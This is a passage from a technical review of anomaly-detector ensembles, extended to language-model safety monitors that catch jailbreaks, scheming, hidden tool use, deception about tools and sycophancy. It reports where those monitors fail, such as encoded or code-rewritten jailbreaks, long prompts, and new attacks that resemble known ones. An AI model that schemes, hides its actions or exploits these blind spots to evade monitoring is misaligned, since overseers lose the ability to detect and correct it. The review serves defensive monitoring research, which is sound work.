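### One member from each family

A simpler approach is to take one detector of each type, such as one logit-based score and one feature-based distance. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a rough test of this in *Agentic Ensemble with Vision-Language Models for Visual Anomaly Detection*. They averaged three detectors at a time, with equal weights, on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects, some with defects.

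| Pool | AUROCs of the members | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Three based on CLIP | 99.2%, 93.6%, 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Three based on feature reconstruction | 98.5%, 98.0%, 95.5% | 99.0% |
| One based on CLIP, two on reconstruction | 99.2%, 98.0%, 95.5% | 99.7% |

The mixed pool did best, and the all-CLIP pool did worse than its best member. But the mixed pool also had stronger detectors in place of two weak CLIP ones, so its advantage could come from variety, accuracy or both.

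In the same study, a vision-language model chose the fusion rule when the detectors disagreed about an image. This added less than 0.1 points for the mixed pool. For the all-CLIP pool, the system located defects as well as the best single detector did on all three measures, with matching results, which suggests that it mostly used that detector's output.

### Rotating known outliers

Engineers often have some novel data, though not of the kind they will meet. They could choose members using all the known shifts except one, test the choice on that one, and repeat this with each shift left out in turn. The table shows a small trial of this using BROAD's published AUROCs for the transformer. For each shift, it lists which of the 17 detectors had the highest average AUROC on the other four shifts, and that detector's AUROC on the shift left out.

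| Shift left out | Detector chosen | AUROC on that shift | Best AUROC of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | DICE | 55.7% | 97.4% |
| Attacks | GradNorm | 65.2% | 85.6% |
| Synthetic images | Mahalanobis, last layer | 69.0% | 77.8% |
| Corrupted images | Mahalanobis, last layer | 83.3% | 95.6% |
| Several labels | Mahalanobis, all layers | 26.1% | 72.5% |

The choices averaged 59.8%, while using the energy score every time would have averaged 75.3%. The all-layer distance looked best in the last row because the shift left out was the only one on which it fails. On the ResNet-50, the same procedure averaged 70.7%, slightly better than the energy score's 68.8%. Choosing by the worst result on the four known shifts instead of the average gave 67.9% on the transformer and 68.0% on the ResNet-50.

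An ensemble should be less erratic than the single detectors in this trial, but success on four known shifts was weak evidence of success on a fifth shift. Similarly, Dang and colleagues found that tuning thresholds on a pool of other threats did not help overall.

### Searching over subsets

With labelled examples, a computer can search directly for the best subset of detectors. In *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Fusion of Deepfake Speech Detectors*, Staněk, Perešíni and colleagues (2026) did this with 36 detectors of computer-generated speech, which have about 69 billion possible subsets. Their algorithm starts each generation with 100 candidate subsets, mixes pairs of them, randomly adds or removes a few detectors, and keeps the candidates with the best trade-offs between error and size. A second version searches over weights instead of subsets.

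The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects real speech as often as it accepts fakes.

| Combination | Equal error rate | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 4.79% | 2.2 billion |
| Average of all 36 | 3.44% | 18.6 billion |
| Best searched subset, averaged | 2.66% | Not stated |
| Logistic regression, 10 detectors | 2.63% | 5.5 billion |
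| Logistic regression, all 36 | 2.57% | 18.6 billion |
| Best searched weights | 2.37% | 6.6 billion |

The average of all 36 detectors beat the best single detector, even though some had error rates above 15%. Removing or down-weighting the poor ones still helped considerably. The evolutionary search mattered less, since ordinary logistic regression with ten detectors did about as well as the best subset the search found. The best weights from the search are based on the pooled results of ten runs, which may make them look slightly better than they are.

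All the better results depend on labelled fakes from another part of the same dataset. Without labels, the search can only optimise a proxy, and a powerful search can easily find ensembles that score well because of the proxy's flaws.

### Learning from past datasets

Meta-learning chooses a detector using results from earlier datasets. In *MetaOOD*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded how well 11 detectors did on past pairs of ordinary and novel datasets. They converted short written descriptions of the datasets and detectors into numerical vectors, and trained a model to predict performance from the vectors. For a new pair of datasets, the system picks the detector with the highest predicted performance. On 24 test pairs, its choices ranked better than those of all 11 alternative strategies, and the differences were statistically significant.

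The system needs the new test data or a description of them, either of which contains some information about the novelty. An engineer who expects "photographs of plants" can write such a description, but only because they know what kind of novelty to expect. A language model that saw only the descriptions chose OpenMax across the tasks, and this simple default also ranked among the top three strategies.

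*M3OOD* extends the method to video and rotates which datasets it holds out. Across 12 tests, it was not significantly better than two simpler strategies, one of which picks whatever performed best on the most similar past dataset. The rotation is also a weaker test than it appears, because when the Kinetics tests were held out, three of their four out-of-distribution datasets had already served as novel data in training.

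Both papers report that averaging every detector's scores did poorly, and both attribute this to the weak detectors. Differences in scale may also have contributed. *MetaOOD* describes this baseline only as an average of scores, and if the scores weren't rescaled first, detectors with large raw scores would have dominated the average.

Other methods postpone the choice until an input arrives. Sample-aware selection picks a different group of detectors for each input, and *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* checks whether any model in a collection flags it. This avoids guessing the novelty in advance, but every extra model adds another chance of a false alarm.

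### A selection procedure

None of these criteria is good enough to use alone. They are more reliable for rejecting members than for ranking them, so the procedure below uses them mainly for rejection.

1. **Start with one detector as a fallback.** Choose the one that did best on similar networks and data. The evidence for this varies by setting, but fixed defaults came close to the best choice in both the Kinetics comparison and *MetaOOD*.
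2. **Add candidates that use different information.** Include a logit-based score, a distance on the penultimate features and a distance over several layers. Measured differences in what these scores miss support the mix. Stopping at about five members is a judgement based mostly on cost.
3. **Remove candidates that fail two checks.** Test each one on the classifier's own errors and on artificially corrupted images, and drop it if it is near or below chance on both. BROAD's figures support using error detection to find poor members, but requiring two failures is a judgement. On BROAD's transformer, this would have removed the same two scores as the original rule, with a clear reason for keeping the all-layer distance. On the ResNet-50, it would have removed nothing.
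4. **Drop near-duplicates.** Measure rank correlations on ordinary data and, for pairs above about 0.9, keep the one that did better in step 3. The cut-off is a judgement. It is much looser than Bhuyan's 0.5 because detectors that agree on ordinary data may still miss different novelties.
5. **Try the combination on several unlike known shifts.** Reject it if it collapses on any of them, and go back to the fallback if it rarely does better. The BROAD trial is a reason not to use these shifts for fine-tuning weights. How large a loss counts as a collapse is a judgement that depends on what a miss would cost.
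6. **Set the threshold on fresh ordinary data.** Score these data with the whole combination, so that the threshold reflects any correlation between members. This follows from how false-alarm rates add up and needs no assumption about the novelty.
7. **Repeat the checks after retraining or replacing the classifier.** BROAD's two networks had different correlations and needed different sets. The transformer's set lost about two points when used on the ResNet-50.

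## Do these findings hold for language-model monitors?

These findings mostly hold for language-model monitors. Feature-based distances beat the energy score in the one direct comparison. Combining signals raises average detection, but a single signal still does better on some kinds of novelty. The evidence is thinner than for images, and much of it concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give answers its developers trained it to refuse.

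### What the signals become in a language model

A guard model is a classifier that labels a prompt or a whole conversation safe or unsafe. It has only two logits, so in a guard built on GPT-2, a small language model with 768 features, at least 766 feature directions have no effect on the energy. A jailbreak that the guard confidently misclassifies as safe also gets a low energy, so the energy score treats it as in-distribution.

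The model that writes the answers has no classes at all. At each step it gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The usual output-side score is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text of $n$ tokens is to the model:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\Big).$$

Like other softmax-based scores, perplexity ignores the overall size of the logits.

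Perplexity also averages over the text, which can hide a short anomaly. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, which gives a perplexity of 4. If ten of those tokens instead have a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity rises to 5.3. If 100 of them are instead mildly unusual, with a probability of 1/16, it rises to 8. A long flattering reply can therefore raise perplexity more than a single false statement does.

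A language model produces a feature vector for every token at every layer, so an engineer using a feature-based detector has to choose which vectors to measure. This choice mostly doesn't arise with image classifiers. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's features can reflect the whole text.

### AdaptiveGuard trains with energy but detects with distance

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) treats new jailbreaks as OOD inputs. In the paper's tests, Llama Guard, an existing guard model, caught 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. It caught 50% of the same prompts when they were rewritten with a template, 20% when they were rewritten as code and 12% when they were encoded.

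Their own guard is a GPT-2 model trained on about 19,000 short prompts. The training loss includes Liu and colleagues' two-margin energy penalty, with 17,176 jailbreak prompts as the outliers. For detection, the finished system uses Mahalanobis distance instead of energy. It averages the features of all tokens in the second-to-last layer and computes the distance from that average to the nearer of two class means, safe and unsafe.

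The paper's abstract reports 96% detection accuracy, but that figure is an F1 score of 96.1%, the harmonic mean of precision (96.8%) and recall (95.5%). The test used 1,050 jailbreaks, made with ten techniques, and 954 ordinary prompts. Yang and colleagues also tried the energy score, a likelihood ratio and ensemble disagreement on the same guard, and all three had lower F1 scores. The energy score did worse even though the training had explicitly pushed the energies of ordinary prompts and jailbreaks apart.

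The 96.1% is probably too high for a deployed system, for three reasons. The training prompts were all under 100 characters, and many jailbreak techniques make a prompt much longer, so the detector could catch many of them by length alone. The guard had also been trained on thousands of other jailbreaks. And the precision depends on a test set in which more than half the prompts were jailbreaks. The reported figures imply that the detector flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts, so if jailbreaks made up 1% of traffic, only about 22% of its alerts would be for actual jailbreaks.

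The false-alarm rate is also higher than the intended 1%. Yang and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of distances on the training prompts, and a network's features tend to fit its training data more closely than new data.

AdaptiveGuard may detect other threats less reliably. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six threats that had got past a commercial guardrail made by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Its detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples as anomalous for four of the threats, and none for the other two, which were new categories of misinformation in ordinary wording. Ming and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, but the misses are plausible. Training a guard to separate safe from unsafe prompts does little to preserve features that distinguish one ordinary-looking topic from another.

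### A nearest-neighbour score in production

Ming and colleagues use a different feature space to find new topics. They encode each conversation with BGE-M3, a general-purpose text encoder separate from the guard, and compute the average cosine distance to the ten nearest training examples. The encoder represents what a text is about, whether or not the guard's task requires that information. This may avoid the overlap problem, in which a network trained without dogs represented them much like cats.

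The system sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of the training examples' scores. It leaves each example out of the bank when scoring it, because the example would otherwise be its own neighbour at distance zero. The system then clusters the flagged conversations and shows a cluster to a person only if it contains at least 30 conversations. This filters out isolated false alarms, but also any new threat that has appeared only a few times.

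The paper gives no separate accuracy for the nearest-neighbour score. The whole system, which also generates training data and retrains the guard, dealt with 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026. But Ming and colleagues write that new harm categories surface mainly through customers' reports, so those results can't be credited to the score.

### kNNGuard is a classifier, not a novelty detector

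Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, also use nearest neighbours, but their bank contains labelled examples of both allowed and forbidden prompts. They report F1 scores that match or beat those of fine-tuned guards across six domains, at 2.7 times the speed of the best comparable guard.

kNNGuard finds the 13 examples nearest to a prompt, weights each by one over its distance, and scores the prompt by the share of the total weight that falls on examples labeled "forbidden". Multiplying every distance by ten leaves that share unchanged, so a prompt far from all the examples can get the same confident score as one close to them. The score discards overall distance much as the softmax discards the overall size of the logits. kNNGuard's results are therefore evidence that a model's features separate known harms, but not that distance can be used to detect new ones.

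*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) shows that a nearest-neighbour monitor can perform worse when prompts are much longer than the examples in its bank, even though length is irrelevant to the label. The standard bank holds 50 short examples of each label. On harmful-content detection, the vote based on the language model's last-token features had an average AUROC of 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens, but only 0.554 for prompts over 1,000 tokens. Features shift as a text gets longer, whatever its content. In a related test on answers about documents, the average distance to the nearest neighbours rose from 0.706 to 0.869 on one model, so a pure novelty score would probably have flagged long inputs just for being long.

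kNNGuard combines this vote with a second one from a sentence encoder. It uses whichever score is farther from 0.5, or a weighted average if the two are about equally far. On long prompts, this did worse than the sentence encoder alone for both language models that Ronchetti tested:

| Language model | Own features | Sentence encoder | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.587 | 0.811 | 0.755 |
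| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.521 | 0.758 | 0.687 |

The combination relies on whichever detector gives the more confident score, but the feature-space detector still gave confident scores on long prompts where it was no longer accurate. Ronchetti added a second bank of longer examples, scored the text every 256 tokens, and averaged the two highest scores. Together these changes raised the combined AUROC from 0.721 to 0.886, averaged over the two models. Scoring in windows also reduces the dilution that affects perplexity, because one harmful passage can determine the result.

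### The MOOD benchmark

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest test. Its benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name.

Existing guard models have trained on so many kinds of harm that it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on a deliberately restricted set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They left out seven kinds of failure and used those for testing:

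- **Jailbreaks.**
- **Deception about tools**, where the assistant pretends that a missing tool exists or that a failed call succeeded.
- **Hidden tool use**, where it conceals actions it has taken.
- **Insecure code.**
- **Scheming**, where its reasoning shows that it suspects a test and plans around it.
- **Extreme sycophancy.**
- **Controlling behaviour**, where it tries to direct the user's life.

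Before guard training, the underlying language models may already have read about the behaviours that the benchmark treats as out-of-distribution. However, Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly in later training, which the benchmark controls.

They tested four types of detector. The first takes the highest score from five guard models, on the theory that the guards will disagree about unfamiliar conversations. The second is the perplexity of a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. The third is the Mahalanobis distance from a single Gaussian fitted to the guard's last-token features on the same conversations. The fourth asks an instruction-following model to rate how certain it is that a conversation is acceptable.

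To combine a guard with a detector, they add the two scores:

$$S = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda S_{\text{OOD}}.$$

They choose the largest $\lambda$ that does not reduce detection of the known kinds of harm, so setting it requires no novel examples. The table gives the share of failures that a guard based on Gemma 2 9B catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
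|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
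| Known kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |

Feng and colleagues' main result is that average recall rose from 39% to 45%, but those averages include the last row, which is in-distribution. On the seven new kinds of failure alone, recall was lower but rose slightly more, from 31.3% to 39.2%.

The other two detectors did less well. The five guards made nearly the same judgements, and using the highest of their five scores caught slightly fewer failures than using a single guard. Adding the instruction-following model's uncertainty raised the average across the seven sets to 34.0%.

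### Which detector catches what

Perplexity helped most with jailbreaks, sycophancy and scheming. It didn't help with deception about tools, where only a few tokens in a long conversation are unusual. Mahalanobis distance did better than perplexity on all three sets involving tools or code, but adding perplexity to it removed most of that gain.

Feng and colleagues plotted the features of a larger guard, based on Qwen2.5 32B, and found that ordinary conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay near that line. Tool use and insecure code lay far from it, and feature-space distance produced the largest relative gains on them. The guard alone caught almost nothing in these two categories, so even those gains were tiny in absolute terms. Detection of insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, while detection of jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

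A change of language apparently moves the features much further than a lie does. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of them, compared with 10.9% for the guard with perplexity and none for the guard alone. The guard with the Mahalanobis detector caught 2.7% of the deception about tools.

Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian cut those false alarms to 7.6% without reducing the average recall. This fix needs few examples, but someone has to notice each new kind of harmless input first.

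### How firm is the gain?

The size of the gain depends on the false-alarm rate. The table repeats the comparison at three rates, using Feng and colleagues' own averages, which include the known kinds of harm.

| Monitor | 0.5% false alarms | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| With perplexity | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| With Mahalanobis | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
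| With both | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

At a 0.5% false-positive rate, the detectors add only one or two points. At 2%, Mahalanobis adds 12 points, but adding perplexity too halves that gain. The two Mahalanobis rows in this table are slightly lower at 1% than in the main results, which give 44.8% and 45.7%. The thresholds depend on very few conversations, since 1% of the 2,160 safe test conversations is about 22.

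When failures are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can make most alerts false. If one conversation in 1,000 contained one of the seven failures, and each were equally common, 100,000 conversations would produce about 39 correct alerts and 999 false ones. The guard alone would produce 31 correct alerts and 999 false ones.

The choice of features matters as much as the choice of detector. The Mahalanobis distance raised the seven-set average by 6.8 points when measured on the guard's last token, but by only 0.6 to 2.1 points when measured on the average or maximum over all tokens, or on the features of the original language model before guard training. Feng and colleagues compared these options on the novel test sets, so if they used that comparison to pick the last token, the reported gain is somewhat optimistic.

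They also report that a small guard with detectors can match a guard 20 times larger. This holds for the Qwen2.5 models, where the 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both detectors averaged 29.9% on the seven sets and the 32-billion-parameter guard alone averaged 28.5%. It doesn't for Gemma 2, where the smallest guard with both detectors averaged 27.4% and the largest guard alone averaged 32.9%. Adding both detectors to that largest Gemma guard gained only 0.4 points, while adding Mahalanobis alone gained 3.0.

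Another option is to train the guard on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues trained guards on six of the seven kinds and tested them on the seventh. To see whether variety itself helped, they compared each result with the share caught by at least one of six guards, each trained on just one of those six kinds. For the smallest Gemma model, varied training raised detection of scheming from 36% to 70% but lowered detection of sycophancy from 50% to 43%. More varied training is therefore useful, but it did not reliably prepare a guard for a kind of failure it hadn't been trained on.

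Other evidence that favours Mahalanobis is probably not independent of the MOOD paper. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites MAAD, a benchmark on which the Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall across seven failure modes. The MAAD paper, *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection for Large Language Model Alignment*, has the same four authors as the MOOD paper and is probably an earlier version of it.

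*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested Mahalanobis distances, the local outlier factor (a nearest-neighbour measure) and several other scores on models trained to behave oddly in certain contexts. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks.

### New attacks that resemble old ones

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks whether a run of attack prompts comes from a method the defender already knows. It uses several prompts so that weak evidence can build up. For each known method $k$, the detector computes a Mahalanobis distance on the target model's features, reduced to at most 32 dimensions, and converts it to a p-value, $p_k$. It averages $-\log p_k$ over the last ten prompts for each method and keeps the smallest average. It raises an alarm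 when this average stays above a threshold $\tau$ for three prompts in a row.

Because the detector uses the smallest average, it treats a stream as known if the stream matches any one known method well. Suppose there are two known methods, and prompts from a new one typically get p-values of 0.01 against the first and 0.2 against the second. The evidence is about 4.6 against the first and 1.6 against the second, so the detector uses 1.6. With a threshold of 2, it would rarely raise an alarm, however different the prompts are from the first method.

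Qian and colleagues held out each of eleven attack methods in turn and measured its margin $\Delta$, the smallest average evidence minus $\tau$. The correlation between the margin and the detection rate was 0.98. New methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect, just as near-OOD images are. In their theory, the window length that guarantees a given detection rate grows with $1/\Delta^2$, so halving the margin requires four times as many prompts.

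The margin is calculated from the same p-values that the detector uses, which makes the correlation less surprising. A defender also can't use the margin as an advance warning, because measuring it requires prompts from the new method. A missed detection may matter less when the guardrail already blocks the method that the new one resembles.

With thresholds chosen to keep false alarms rare, the ten-prompt detector detected 46% of switches to an unseen method within 500 prompts. A version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. In a replay of recorded attacks, adding either version to two existing guardrails increased the share of successful attacks they intercepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. This assumes that sending a prompt for stricter review stops the harmful answer. The streams contained only attacks, so these results do not show how often the detector would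 interrupt ordinary users.
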